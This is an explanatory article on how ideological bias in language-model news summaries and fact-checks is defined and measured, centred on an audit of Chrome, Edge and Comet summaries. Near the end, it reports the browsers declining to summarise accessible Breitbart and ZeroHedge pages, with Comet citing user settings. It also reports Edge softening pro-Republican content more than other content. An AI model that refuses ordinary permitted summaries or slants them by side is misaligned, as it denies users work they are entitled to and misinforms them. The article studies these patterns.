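# Ideological bias of language models in news summaries, headlines and fact-checks

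## What counts as ideological bias in these tasks, and how is it measured?

Ideological bias in a language model is a systematic tendency of its output to favour the political left or right. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text; ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot run on such models. People now use them for work that journalists used to do, such as summarising news articles, writing headlines (and sometimes whole articles), and judging whether political claims are true. Most research on bias in these tasks concerns English-language news and American politics, so "left" and "right" mostly refer to roughly the positions of Democrats and Republicans.

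Readers can ask a chatbot to summarise the news, or use the assistants built into Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet browser to summarise whatever page is open. Newsrooms use models to draft headlines and summaries, and automated fact-checkers return a verdict on a claim that a user pastes in. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10% of people worldwide use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% in 2025, though only 1% call AI their main source. Among those weekly users, 34% ask for summaries and 33% ask whether a news source is reliable. Weekly use is higher among people on the far left (16%) and far right (15%). The growth came largely from Asia, Africa, Latin America and southern and eastern Europe; Press Gazette noted that use is not rising in the UK and the US. These figures cover only standalone chatbots, not browser summaries,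 which readers may not think of as chatbot use.

### Inherited and introduced bias

*Slant* is the degree to which a text favours the left or the right through what it includes, what it stresses or how it is worded. A text can be strongly slanted without containing a false sentence. *The Media Bias Detector* (Haider, Tohidi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a journalist writing about the economy who dwells on high inflation and leaves out high employment.

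This kind of selection seems to be more common than slanted wording. In *In Plain Sight*, Fan, White and colleagues had annotators read how Fox News, the New York Times and the Huffington Post each covered the same 100 events, and mark every passage likely to sway a reader's feelings about a main figure in the story. Of the 1,727 passages they marked, 72% relied on the choice of information and 28% on wording. In one event, Democratic presidential candidates called for the release of the Mueller report, the special counsel's report on Russian interference in the 2016 election. Fox News wrote that the candidates "wasted no time", which is slant by wording. It also mentioned that several of them were collecting supporters' email addresses along the way, a detail that would be harmless in an article about campaigning but here makes the candidates look opportunistic.

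When a model summarises such an article, slant in the summary can have two origins. *Inherited bias* is slant that was already in the article or sources the model was given. *Introduced bias* is slant in the output that was not in the input. A short invented article shows the difference:

> The state senate voted 21 to 18 on Tuesday for a long-overdue rise in the minimum wage, from $12 to $15 an hour. Supporters expect higher pay for 200,000 workers. A restaurant association expects the loss of 9,000 jobs.

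| Summary | Where the slant comes from |
|---|---|
| The senate voted 21 to 18 for a long-overdue rise in the minimum wage to $15. Supporters expect higher pay for 200,000 workers; a restaurant association expects 9,000 lost jobs. | "Long-overdue" is the article's own phrase: inherited, to the left |
| The senate voted 21 to 18 to raise the minimum wage to $15. A restaurant association expects the loss of 9,000 jobs. | The model dropped the supporters' forecast: introduced by selection, to the right |
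| The senate rammed through a $15 minimum wage, 21 to 18. Supporters expect higher pay for 200,000 workers; a restaurant association expects 9,000 lost jobs. | "Rammed through" is the model's phrase: introduced by wording, to the right |

The summary that omits the supporters also omits "long-overdue", so a single summary can both add slant and remove it. Weakening a source's slant is called *attenuation*, and it is asymmetric if a model does it more often to one side than to the other.

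In fact-checks, the verdict can also be biased. Suppose a reader asks a model about both forecasts, and the model rates the pay forecast "mostly true" and the jobs forecast "false" even though the evidence for each is equally good. Those ratings are biased even if the wording is neutral. To detect this bias, a researcher needs to know how good the evidence for each claim is. Counting the "false" verdicts for each party will mislead if one party's claims in the sample are more often false.

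Confusing bias inherited from the source articles with bias introduced by the summariser can reverse a result. Steen and Markert (2023), in *Bias in News Summarization*, showed this for gender. In their collection of CNN and Daily Mail articles, 62% of the gendered words were male. They ran some deliberately simple summarisers on these articles. One copied the first three sentences, so it could not add bias. Another picked sentences that mention men in sports stories and women in family stories. When measured against equal mention of both sexes, where 0 means no bias, the copying program scored 0.12 and the sexist one 0.02. When Steen and Markert measured against the mix in the articles instead, the scores were 0.00 and 0.10, which is the right order. But a third program, which only wrote longer summaries for sports stories than for family stories, was still misjudged on this second measure,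 scoring 0.14, worse than the sexist one. The same problem could arise with left-right bias, since outlets of different leanings also cover different subjects.

### Three standards that can conflict

Whether any of the three summaries above counts as biased depends on the standard. *Fidelity to the source* requires a summary to keep the article's slant. *Equal treatment of both sides* allows the model to change the slant if it handles left and right articles alike, so a model that strips "long-overdue" from an article in favour of the wage rise should also strip "job-killing" from an article against it. *Balance of the output* requires the summary to favour neither side, whatever the article's slant.

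Fidelity, balance and equal treatment can conflict. A faithful summary of a partisan article keeps the article's slant, so it is not balanced. If the article presents only one side's case, a model can balance the summary only by adding material that the article does not contain, or by cutting until little is left. A model that halves the slant of every article it summarizes treats the articles equally, but its summaries are not faithful.

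Steen and Markert chose fidelity to the input over equal representation, which they argue would force a summariser to counteract its input and so report its contents less faithfully. Fidelity seems right for a browser button that summarises a page the reader has chosen to open. It is less obviously right for a chatbot that picks the sources itself, because a reader who asks what happened to a wage bill has not asked for a particular newspaper's view.

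Haider and colleagues stress that a neutral text is not the same as an unbiased one. If the evidence for the restaurant association's forecast were worthless, giving it equal space would favour one side, which is known as false balance. To measure bias directly, a researcher would need an unbiased account for comparison, and there is usually none on contested questions. Haider and colleagues therefore score only how far an article's text aligns with Democratic or Republican positions, and decline to give articles or publishers a "bias score".

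Other researchers write their standard into the instructions they give a model. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of Wikipedia and the AI-written encyclopedia Grokipedia, had models rate articles for neutrality using a definition modelled on Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy. The researchers thought the word had too many meanings to leave undefined, but they also re-ran 100 article pairs without the definition as a check. Two studies may disagree about whether a model leans only because they applied different standards.

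### Scoring the article and the summary on one scale

The most direct method is to rate an article and its summary in the same way and compare the ratings. With thousands of texts, researchers usually use a *scoring model*, a language model or classifier that rates the slant of texts. In the largest such study, *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) took 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets and collected a summary of each from the browsers Chrome, Edge and Comet. They then used GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, to score every article and summary with the same prompt, on a scale from −2 (far left) through 0 (centre) to 2 (far right). If an article scores −1 and its summary 0, the browser has weakened a left slant, and if an article scores 0 and its summary 1, the browser has introduced a right slant.

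The prompt defines framing that favours redistribution, immigration, abortion rights or action on climate change as left, and framing that favours limited government, lower taxes or traditional values as right. Xia and colleagues also told the model to rate the author's own framing and ignore the views of people whom the author merely quotes. This is sensible, because otherwise any report of a politician's speech would be rated as sharing the politician's views. But Fan and colleagues found that almost half of the slant by selection in their articles was in quotations, which let an outlet include statements it would not make itself. A scoring model that follows the instruction strictly may miss some of this slant.

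To check the scores, two people rated 25 of the articles and their 75 summaries by hand. They agreed with each other on 79% of the texts, and GPT-5.2 agreed with one of them on 80%. The F1 score, a stricter measure that gives all five points of the scale equal weight even when some are rare, was only .47. Most disagreements were between neighbouring points, such as −1 and 0.

Xia and colleagues treat that as reassuring, and it is for placing an article roughly on the spectrum, but less so for measuring change. Of the 2,919 articles that GPT-5.2 put on the left, 2,904 scored −1, so nearly every case of attenuation on that side is a move of one point, the same size as the usual error. These errors also do not cancel out. An article that gets −1 by mistake will often have a summary that gets a correct 0, and the pair then looks like attenuation although the browser did not change the slant.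 How much of the measured effect arises this way depends on how often the scoring model would give different scores to two texts of equal slant.

A before-and-after score also measures only the net change. For the wage summary that dropped both "long-overdue" and the supporters' forecast, the score might move from −1 to 0. The summary would then seem neutral, even though the model had removed one slant and added another.

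### Swapping one name or word

A *minimal pair* is two inputs that are the same except for one politically charged word or name. Any systematic difference between the outputs must therefore come from how the model handles that word or name, not from bias inherited from the rest of the input.

To measure gender bias in summaries, Steen and Markert started with 683 newswire documents in which linguists had already marked every person and every pronoun referring to that person. They produced 20 versions of each document, changing first names, pronouns and titles so that half of the people read as men and half as women. They ran the summarisers on all 13,660 versions and counted which people appeared in the summaries. Their inclusion score is the ratio of the two groups' odds of appearing, minus one. If men appear in 60% of the summaries that could have mentioned them and women in 50%, the odds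 are 1.5 and 1, and the score is 0.5. A score of 0 means men and women are equally likely to be included. The models they tested scored close to 0, and the bias they found was mostly in people and details that the models made up.

Politicians' names are harder to swap than first names, because a new name can make a sentence false or absurd. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, therefore kept only sentences that still work with a different name, which rules out phrases like "US President Donald Trump". They took 450 sentences from European news, inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into each, and asked seven models in six languages whether the sentence was positive, negative or neutral towards the person named. For example, the answer for "X has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict"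 should be the same whoever X is.

For each sentence, Elbouanani and colleagues computed the entropy of the answers, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the share of names that received a given label. Entropy is zero when all 1,319 names get the same label and largest when the labels split evenly. The average over all sentences was above zero for every model in every language. Entropy measures how much the labels vary with the name but not which side benefits, so they also averaged the labels by political family. The models rated sentences more positively with left, centre-left and centrist politicians in them and more negatively with right and far-right ones. Replacing the real names with invented ones reduced the inconsistency but did not remove it. This is good evidence that a name alone can shift how a model labels a single sentence, but a model with this weakness could still summarise an article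 about the same politician fairly.

Swaps also affect the models used to score bias. In *How Stable are LLM Bias Judgments?*, Maab, Hassan and Haider took 3,700 sentences from American news and replaced the person or group each was about with a pronoun or a vague phrase ("Democrats" became "they" or "a certain group"). A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model then changed its left, centre or right label for about a quarter of the sentences, but changed its judgment of whether a sentence was biased for only 4%. Some of the changes in left, centre or right labels are probably guesswork, since the model labelled only 48% of the original sentences correctly for leaning.

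Maab and colleagues also tried swapping opposed groups. One sentence in their data calls Black Lives Matter a religious cult hostile to Christianity; in the swapped version, Christianity is the cult and is hostile to Black Lives Matter. The two sentences express different politics, so a model that labels them differently may be right. A minimal pair is useful for measuring bias only if the correct answer is the same for both sentences.

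### Comparing a summary with left and right coverage

Another approach compares embeddings of summaries and partisan news coverage, without asking any model for a political judgement. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a model computes to represent a text, and texts with similar content get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which treats two lists as vectors and divides their dot product by the product of their magnitudes. It equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. If a supposedly neutral summary is closer to right-wing coverage of an event than to left-wing coverage, the summary may lean right.

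Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, applied this to Qwen2.5-7B, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, all of which their makers have since replaced. They used 1,018 political events that left, centre and right outlets had all covered, according to labels from the rating service AllSides. For each event, they asked each model to summarise the centre outlet's article in a neutral tone. They then computed embeddings of the summary, one left article and one right article, and compared the summary's similarity to each article.

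All four models' summaries were about equally close to both sides' coverage. Gemini's were slightly closer to the right than GPT's (by 0.005), DeepSeek's (0.004) and Qwen's (0.003). With a thousand events, these gaps are statistically significant, but they are tiny, the largest being about a seventh of a standard deviation. The other three models did not differ significantly from one another. Zhang and colleagues claim that the better summaries, meaning those close to both sides' coverage, lean left. But a sentence earlier they report that these summaries tend to be closer to the right's coverage, so the claim has no clear support.

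Even a larger gap would be hard to interpret. Embeddings reflect subject matter, length, quotations and house style as well as politics, so a summary might resemble right-wing coverage because both are short. Embeddings can also fail to capture the wording that matters most. Adding "long-overdue" or "rammed through" to the wage story would slant it in opposite directions, but would change almost none of its content and probably little of its embedding.

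A left-right gap of zero doesn't necessarily mean a summary is neutral either, because the centre article may itself be closer to one side's coverage, and a faithful summary would inherit that. Subtracting the article's own gap from the summary's would correct for this, but Zhang and colleagues compared only the summaries. The problem doesn't affect their comparison between models, since all four summarised the same articles. That comparison supports the claim that Gemini's summaries were very slightly closer to right-wing coverage than GPT's, but not the much stronger claim that Gemini leans right.

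### Outlet ratings and the errors of scoring models

AllSides and Media Bias/Fact Check rate the political leaning of whole news organisations. Researchers often use this rating, the *outlet leaning*, as a measure of each article's slant, because it covers thousands of articles without separate ratings for each one. Xia and colleagues sorted their 15 outlets by the Media Bias/Fact Check rating, with cut-offs at −3.5 and +3.5. CNN, NBC News and the Guardian are all rated −3.6, so they fall in the left group by 0.1 points.

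The audit's own data show that an outlet's left or right label often does not fit its individual articles. Left and right outlets supplied 9,076 of the articles, but GPT-5.2 found a slant in only 5,396 articles from all 15 outlets. It therefore scored at least 3,680 articles from left and right outlets, about 40%, as centre. The Wall Street Journal is in the right group with a rating of +4.2, but when Haider and colleagues scored individual articles, they found it the most neutral of ten large publishers, probably because it writes so much about business.

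Studies disagree on how well an outlet's label predicts the leaning of its articles. Park, Mergerson and colleagues, in *Misinformation Detection Algorithms and Fairness across Political Ideologies*, had journalism experts label political articles without seeing the source, and concluded that outlet labels are "decent proxies" for leaning. They also cite an earlier comparison of 460 articles on guns and immigration in which more than half did not match their outlet's label, though non-experts labeled those articles. Part of the gap may come from the mix of outlets, because Park and colleagues drew half of their sample from sources with a poor reputation for accuracy, which may be more uniformly partisan than a national newspaper. They also found that outlet labels were little better than a coin toss at predicting whether an article was true. Fact-checking studies that treat everything from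 a "reliable" outlet as true are therefore much less justified than slant studies that treat everything from a "left" outlet as left.

Scoring every article separately avoids the outlet problem, but the scoring model may detect one side's slant more readily than the other's. Suppose an even-handed summariser turns 100 left-leaning articles into 100 left-leaning summaries, and 100 right-leaning articles into 100 equally slanted right-leaning ones. If the scoring model detects the slant in 90 of the left-leaning summaries but only 70 of the right-leaning ones, and labels the rest neutral, the summariser will appear to lean left.

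Scoring the articles with the same model that scores the summaries does not necessarily help. Suppose the model misses slant at random, at the same rates of 10% for left-leaning texts and 30% for right-leaning ones. Out of 100 left and 100 right articles, it will identify 90 and 70. It will then call the summaries of 9 of those left articles and 21 of those right articles neutral. The summariser will seem to tone down the right three times as often as the left, although it has toned down nothing. This false difference disappears only if the scoring model misses the slant in the same stories both times.

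Real scoring models do err unevenly, and not always in this direction. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports that a classifier built from two language models recognised right-leaning texts more reliably than left-leaning ones in both test sets. A scoring model that is fair on one topic may also be unfair on another. When Zhang and colleagues asked their four models to label news articles, all four erred towards the right on elections, but three erred towards the left on race and racism.

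The zero point of a scale can also be wrong. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), three judge models gave a clearly left-wing answer an average score of 50.1, a clearly right-wing answer −62.3 and a balanced answer 15.5, with positive numbers for the left. A constant shift has little effect on a before-and-after comparison, but it would make a balanced summary scored on its own look left-leaning. The right-wing answer was also 78 points from the balanced one, while the left-wing answer was only 35 points away. Unless the right-wing answer really was that much more extreme, toning down a right-wing text would change the score more than toning down a left-wing text by the same amount.

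Using several scoring models, as *PoliticsBench* and *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* do, guards against the quirks of any one model but not against a lean they share. The three judges in *PoliticsBench* agreed closely with one another while placing the balanced answer left of centre. Consistent scores are also weak evidence that a judge is unbiased. Haider and colleagues ran GPT-4o five times on the same 50 articles and got almost identical scores. Its scores also matched those of three doctoral students in communication about as well as the students' matched each other's, but Haider and colleagues say that both the model and the humans could be biased.

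A study could settle the matter with a sample of texts labelled by people of differing politics, if the sample were large enough to show the error rate on each side separately. Researchers could then correct each side's count by dividing it by the share of that side's texts that were recognised. In the example above, 90 divided by 0.9 and 70 divided by 0.7 both give 100. Few studies have such a sample. If the 100 texts that Xia and colleagues checked by hand resembled the rest of their data, only about 15 of them leaned right. A recognition rate estimated from 15 texts is uncertain by some 20 percentage points either way, which is as large as the gap that produced the false result in the example.

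## Does summarising a single article change its political slant?

Summarising usually moves an article a little towards the political centre. Most of the evidence comes from the browser audit by Xia and colleagues, who found that Chrome, Edge and Comet often softened slanted articles and seldom added slant to neutral ones. But Edge softened right-leaning articles far more often than left-leaning ones, and all three browsers toned down praise of Republicans more often than criticism of them.

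### How the audit worked

The audit began with 1,000 political articles from each of 15 American outlets, published from January 2024 to June 2025. The left-leaning outlets were MSNBC, the New York Times, CNN, NBC News and the Guardian. The centrist outlets were the Associated Press, Reuters, The Hill, Forbes and CBS News. The right-leaning outlets were Reason, The Free Press, the Wall Street Journal, One America News Network and Fox News. In February and March 2026, a script opened each article in each of the three browsers and ran the browser's own summary function, starting a new conversation every time so that one summary could not affect the next. The researchers dropped videos, very short pieces and any article that not all three browsers had summarised, which left 13,777 articles and 41,331 summaries.

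The browsers all summarised the same articles, so a consistent difference between two browsers must come from the browsers themselves, though not necessarily from their language models. Each company can add instructions that outsiders do not see, and the audit cannot separate their effect from the model's. The researchers also used Edge through an institutional subscription but Chrome and Comet without one, which may have affected the summaries.

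GPT-5.2 gave every text a left-right score from −2 to 2 and labelled it as positive, neutral or negative towards Democrats and, separately, towards Republicans. It agreed with the human rater on 80% of texts for the left-right score, 92% for the Democrat label and 82% for the Republican label.

The browsers were about equally accurate for left and right outlets, and no single browser was significantly more accurate for either side. GPT-5.5 checked the summaries sentence by sentence. In an average summary, it judged that the article fully supported 82.8% of sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The remaining 14.7% contained something that the article neither supported nor contradicted. Edge had the highest share of fully supported sentences (88.3%) and Chrome the lowest (76.6%).

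Small inaccuracies can slant a summary. One article reported that Donald Trump "has made few attempts" to reconcile with Nikki Haley, his former rival for the Republican nomination, and her supporters. The summary changed this to no attempts, which makes Trump look more stubborn than the article did.

### How often did the browsers remove or add slant?

On average across the three browsers, 28.3% of the 2,919 left-leaning articles and 33.3% of the 2,477 right-leaning ones received a less slanted summary. Of the 8,381 neutral articles, 94.7% received a neutral summary.

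Xia and colleagues put the rate of introduced slant at 2.6%. This appears to be the average of two rates, one for neutral articles that gained a left slant and one for those that gained a right slant. If 94.7% of neutral articles stayed neutral, 5.3% gained a slant. There were also many more neutral articles than slanted ones, so about 440 neutral articles per browser gained a slant, compared with about 1,650 slanted articles that became milder. By this count, the browsers weakened slant about four times as often as they introduced it, whereas the ratio between the published rates, 30.8% and 2.6%, is about twelve.

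Both counts include scoring errors, some that look like softening and some that look like added slant. The total number of texts with each label is more reliable, because the two kinds of error cancel out in the totals if GPT-5.2 errs in the same way on articles and summaries.

| | Left-leaning | Neutral | Right-leaning | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 2,919 | 8,381 | 2,477 | −0.019 |
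| Edge summaries | 2,182 | 10,303 | 1,292 | −0.063 |
| Chrome summaries | 2,294 | 9,350 | 2,133 | −0.007 |
| Comet summaries | 2,666 | 8,642 | 2,469 | −0.004 |

The number of slanted texts fell by 36% in Edge and 18% in Chrome, but by only 5% in Comet, even though Comet seemed to soften about a fifth of slanted articles. If both Comet figures are right, at least about 7% of the neutral articles must have gained a slant. Either Comet adds slant nearly as often as it removes it, or GPT-5.2 often gives different scores to an article and an equally slanted summary. The totals don't show which. Random scoring errors would not cause the larger drops in Edge and Chrome.

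Some of the reduction may come from the way summaries report opinions. The scoring prompt instructed GPT-5.2 to disregard views that an author merely describes. If a columnist writes that a higher minimum wage will ruin restaurants, that is the columnist's own slant. If the summary reads "the author argues that a higher minimum wage will ruin restaurants", it only describes a view, and GPT-5.2 may score it as neutral. The attribution helps readers by marking the claim as opinion, but the summary still gives only one side's case.

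Summaries can also be more negative or fearful than the articles they condense. Xia and colleagues read 159 articles that were neutral in tone but whose summaries were negative in all three browsers, and 70 whose summaries all expressed fear that the article did not. Most of these summaries brought criticism or conflict to the front and dropped the context that tempered it. For example, an MSNBC article spent 20 paragraphs on the promised "DOGE dividend checks", payments to the public out of savings from Elon Musk's cost-cutting programme, and included arithmetic and quotations from both sides. The summaries opened by saying that the payments were almost certainly not going to happen. If this happens more to one side's policies, the selection of material creates a political slant even when every sentence is true.

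### Why a large gap in rates leaves a small shift in the mean

Edge softened 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones. Chrome and Comet softened both at similar rates (28% of right-leaning and 30% of left-leaning articles in Chrome, 19% and 21% in Comet). Yet the mean scores in the table hardly differ.

To get the mean for the articles, multiply each score by the number of articles that received it, add the results and divide by the total:

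(−2 × 15 − 1 × 2,904 + 1 × 2,278 + 2 × 199) / 13,777 = −0.019

The same calculation gives −0.063 for Edge's summaries, so Edge moved the average text 0.044 points to the left. This is equivalent to moving one article in 23 by one point. Chrome and Comet moved the average text just over 0.01 points to the right.

The shift is small partly because six in ten articles were neutral, and nearly all of those stayed neutral. The moves among the others mostly cancel out. Edge softened about 1,310 right-leaning articles, which moves the mean left, and about 990 left-leaning ones, which moves it right. The difference of 320 articles moves the mean across all 13,777 by only 0.023 points. The rest of Edge's shift comes from articles that moved by two points and from neutral articles that gained a slant. Across all three browsers, the moves cancel almost exactly, since 28.3% of 2,919 and 33.3% of 2,477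 are both about 825.

Edge tones down about half of right-leaning articles and a third of left-leaning ones, so the small mean does not show that it treats the two sides equally. The mean applies to someone who reads all 15 outlets equally, and few people do.

Edge's summaries also changed the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning texts more than the mean suggests. The original articles included 118 left-leaning texts for every 100 right-leaning ones, while Edge's summaries included 169. For Chrome and Comet the figure was 108, so their summaries were slightly more balanced than the articles.

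### Why does Edge soften the right more?

Edge is more likely to soften right-leaning articles than left-leaning ones, even after accounting for topic and length. Xia and colleagues fitted a regression that controls for both, as well as for the outlet's leaning and whether an article runs against that leaning. Based on its coefficients, the odds that Edge will soften a right-leaning article are about four times the odds for a left-leaning one.

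To see how Edge was summarising articles, the researchers read three summaries of each of 15 articles. Comet summarised one article as arguing that it is misleading to blame Trump for something. Edge summarised the same article as discussing whether Trump is responsible and arguing that the criticism oversimplifies the facts.

Xia and colleagues also examined how Edge's summaries begin. Edge usually introduces a "clear, concise summary", but in 3.5% of cases it calls the summary neutral instead. It did so for 6.6% of articles favourable to Republicans and 1.9% of those favourable to Democrats, or about 55 summaries against 14. This difference is too large to be chance. The researchers conclude that Edge may be biased towards toning down pro-Republican content.

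The openings in which a summary describes itself as neutral are good evidence that Edge handles the two kinds of article differently, but they are too rare to account for much of the softening. Of the 835 pro-Republican articles, Edge softened about 440 and Chrome about 335. Even if all 55 summaries with this opening had been softened only because of whatever produced it, about half of the gap would remain. Some of the 55 may also have been scored as more neutral than they are, because the scoring prompt did not tell GPT-5.2 to ignore such openings.

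Edge may soften right-leaning articles more often because it tones down heated language in general, rather than because of political bias. It reduced anger in 73% of the articles that expressed it, compared with 53% for Chrome and 42% for Comet. If right-leaning articles carry more of their slant in heated wording, and left-leaning ones more in their choice of facts, Edge would soften the right more often even while treating both sides the same way. The scores give this some support: GPT-5.2 rated 199 articles as strongly right and only 15 as strongly left, and the prompt reserves those scores for emotionally charged or one-sided writing. But the strongly right-leaning articles cannot account for the gap. Even if Edge softened all of them, it must also have softened about 49% of the moderately right-leaning articles, compared with 34% of those on the left.

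A rule applied equally to both sides could still affect moderately slanted left-wing and right-wing articles differently. To distinguish such a rule from special treatment of the right, researchers would need minimal pairs, meaning two versions of the same article, one with a left-wing slant and one with an equally strong right-wing slant. The audit used only real articles, so it cannot show which explanation is correct. It does show that the asymmetry is specific to Edge, because Chrome and Comet summarised the same articles without it.

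### Praise and criticism of the parties

The labels for stance towards each party show a different asymmetry, and this one appears in all three browsers.

| Articles that GPT-5.2 labelled | Number | Softened by Edge | by Chrome | by Comet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Democratic | 752 | 37% | 38% | 30% | 34.9% |
| Anti-Democratic | 2,136 | 37% | 33% | 30% | 33.3% |
| Pro-Republican | 835 | 53% | 40% | 31% | 41.2% |
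| Anti-Republican | 4,203 | 24% | 24% | 20% | 22.6% |

Xia and colleagues think that much of this may come from the articles. They read 20 articles, five of each kind, and the 60 summaries of them. They found that praise often consists of positive framing or one-sided quotation, which is easily lost in a summary. Criticism more often consists of substantive points about a politician or policy, and a summary that left these out would have little content.

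In their regression, browsers were much less likely to soften the stance towards Republicans in articles about Trump's court cases, which fits this account. A faithful summary has to include a criminal conviction, which is damaging however neutrally it is worded.

The browsers softened praise of Democrats in 34.9% of cases and criticism of them in 33.3%, a gap of less than two percentage points, compared with almost nineteen for Republicans. If criticism were simply harder to neutralise than praise, the gap should be about the same for both parties.

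The researchers explain the gap between the parties by saying that criticism of Democrats is often a side theme in articles that mainly praise Republicans, so a summary can drop it. Of the anti-Democratic articles, 27% were also pro-Republican, while 14% of the anti-Republican articles were also pro-Democratic. This difference is probably too small to explain the gap. If the browsers treated both parties alike but softened criticism more often when it accompanied praise of the other party, they would have to soften such criticism 93% of the time and other criticism only 11% of the time to produce the observed rates of 33.3% for criticism of Democrats and 22.6% for criticism of Republicans. No rate in the table is higher than 53%. If they softened the accompanying criticism half the time, the overlap would explain about 4 of the 11 points between the parties.

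Scoring errors could also widen the gap between praise and criticism, because pro-Republican articles are rare. Suppose GPT-5.2 wrongly labels 1% of neutral articles as pro-Republican and another 1% as anti-Republican. This would add about 87 mislabelled articles to each group, making up a tenth of the pro-Republican group but only a fiftieth of the anti-Republican one. Their summaries would mostly look "softened". But pro-Democratic articles are rare too, so scoring errors should also produce a gap for Democrats, and the data hardly show one.

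The table seems to show two separate effects. First, all three browsers soften criticism of Democrats more often than criticism of Republicans, by about ten points. Some of that difference could well come from what the criticism is about. Second, Edge softens praise of Republicans much more than praise of Democrats, while Chrome and Comet soften praise of the two parties about equally. The articles alone cannot explain this second effect, since all three browsers had the same articles.

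Overall, the summaries were slightly more favourable to both parties than the articles were. They toned down a larger share of pro-Republican articles (41.2%) than anti-Republican ones (22.6%), but there were five times as many anti-Republican articles, so they toned down about 950 critical articles and only about 340 favourable ones. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average stance towards Republicans rose from −0.24 in the articles to −0.21 in Edge and Comet and −0.20 in Chrome. The average for Democrats rose from −0.10 to −0.06 in Edge and −0.07 in Comet and Chrome. The gap between the parties changed by less than 0.02 in every browser.

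### Shifts by topic

The direction of the shift depends on the subject. For each of 19 topics, Xia and colleagues calculated

shift = (L→N − R→N) + (N→R − N→L),

where L→N is the share of left-leaning articles with a neutral summary, N→R the share of neutral articles with a right-leaning summary, and so on. A positive number means that the summaries moved to the right.

Summaries of immigration articles moved clearly to the left. The browsers neutralised 36% of right-leaning articles but only 16% of left-leaning ones, and 10% of neutral articles gained a left slant while 2% gained a right slant. The net shift was 28 percentage points to the left, compared with 17 for articles on gender and diversity programmes and 13 for articles on abortion. Summaries moved to the right on Israel and the Middle East, where the browsers neutralised 45% of left-leaning and 33% of right-leaning articles. They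 also moved to the right, by smaller margins, on guns, religion and the economy.

Xia and colleagues compare this with *issue ownership*, the idea in political science that voters trust one party more on particular issues. Summaries seem to move left on issues that Democrats "own", such as abortion, and right on Republican ones, such as guns. The pattern is suggestive at best. Immigration is traditionally a Republican issue, but summaries of immigration articles moved strongly to the left. For religion and the economy, the rates for left and right articles differ by only three or four points. The sample also contained just 162 articles on guns and 188 on abortion, and only some of them were slanted.

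The scoring prompt may explain part of the shift on immigration and gender. It lists support for immigration and LGBTQ+ rights as signs of left-leaning framing, but gives no equally specific sign for the right, such as support for border enforcement. GPT-5.2 may therefore detect left slant on these topics more reliably than right slant. If it detects right slant in an article but misses it in the summary, the browser appears to have softened the article. A test with human ratings on these topics would show how much of the shift is real.

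### Drift towards the outlet, and pages the browsers would not summarise

When the summary of a neutral article had a slant, it usually matched the outlet's. Among neutral articles from left-leaning outlets, 6% had a left-leaning summary and almost none had a right-leaning one. Among those from right-leaning outlets, 9% had a right-leaning summary and 1% had a left-leaning one.

By contrast, the browsers more often softened articles that ran against their outlet's leaning. They softened 62% of right-leaning articles in left-leaning outlets, compared with 42% of those in centrist outlets. For left-leaning articles, the figures were 45% in right-leaning outlets and 41% in centrist ones.

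One possible cause is that the model adjusts the summary to fit the outlet's name on the page. Experiments that change only the outlet's name show that the name can affect a model's output. Xia and colleagues also acknowledge that neutral articles from different outlets may differ in content.

Scoring error would also produce both patterns. If GPT-5.2 wrongly scores a Fox News article as neutral, the article probably has a mild right slant that GPT-5.2 missed, because most slanted articles at Fox lean right. A faithful summary will keep that slant, and if GPT-5.2 detects it there, the summary will seem to have drifted right. Similarly, a "left-leaning" article at Fox is more likely to be a mislabelled neutral one, and if it is, its summary will look softened. The drift is therefore weak evidence that browsers respond to the outlet.

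The audit does not include Breitbart, a right-wing news site, or ZeroHedge, a financial and political blog. Xia and colleagues had considered including both, but the browsers consistently declined to summarise their pages, although the articles were accessible. Comet, for example, said it could not access Breitbart pages because of the user's or organisation's settings.

The reason for the refusals is unknown. It could be a list of blocked sites, an arrangement with publishers or a technical restriction on the sites themselves. Xia and colleagues report no similar refusals for a left-wing outlet, but the most left-leaning outlet in their sample is MSNBC, so a site further to the left might also have been refused. For readers of Breitbart, a refusal matters more than a one-point change in slant. Because of the refusals, the audit also cannot show how browsers treat the most partisan right-wing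 writing.

### Studies of other models

Xia and colleagues cite one comparable study, *What Stays and What Goes* (2026) by Savgira, Kreiss and Hosseinmardi, which tested standalone chatbots with the researchers' own prompts. According to Xia and colleagues, it also found that summarising reduces ideological slant, and that summaries of articles from liberal and conservative outlets differ. The softening therefore does not seem to depend on the browsers' built-in instructions. This does not settle whether chatbots soften one side more than the other, and the three products in the audit differed on that.

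*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) measured changes in tone rather than political slant. Four small or older models summarised 1,000 interviews from the broadcasters NPR and CNN, and GPT-4o-mini labelled each interview and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the interview's in 22% to 26% of cases, depending on the model.

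Most of these changes cancel out, as they do in Comet. In GPT-3.5's summaries, 11.2% of the texts went from negative to neutral and 8.6% from neutral to negative, so the share of negative texts fell by less than three percentage points. A change of tone also doesn't show which party benefits, because an interview can be negative about either party.

A later version of the paper, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, added two newer models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B. The label changed even more often with these models, in 45.9% and 41.9% of interviews respectively. A reviewer objected that the method gives each text a single label, although many texts mix positive and negative points. A slight change of emphasis can therefore flip the label of a mixed interview, so these rates may overstate how much the summaries differ from the interviews.

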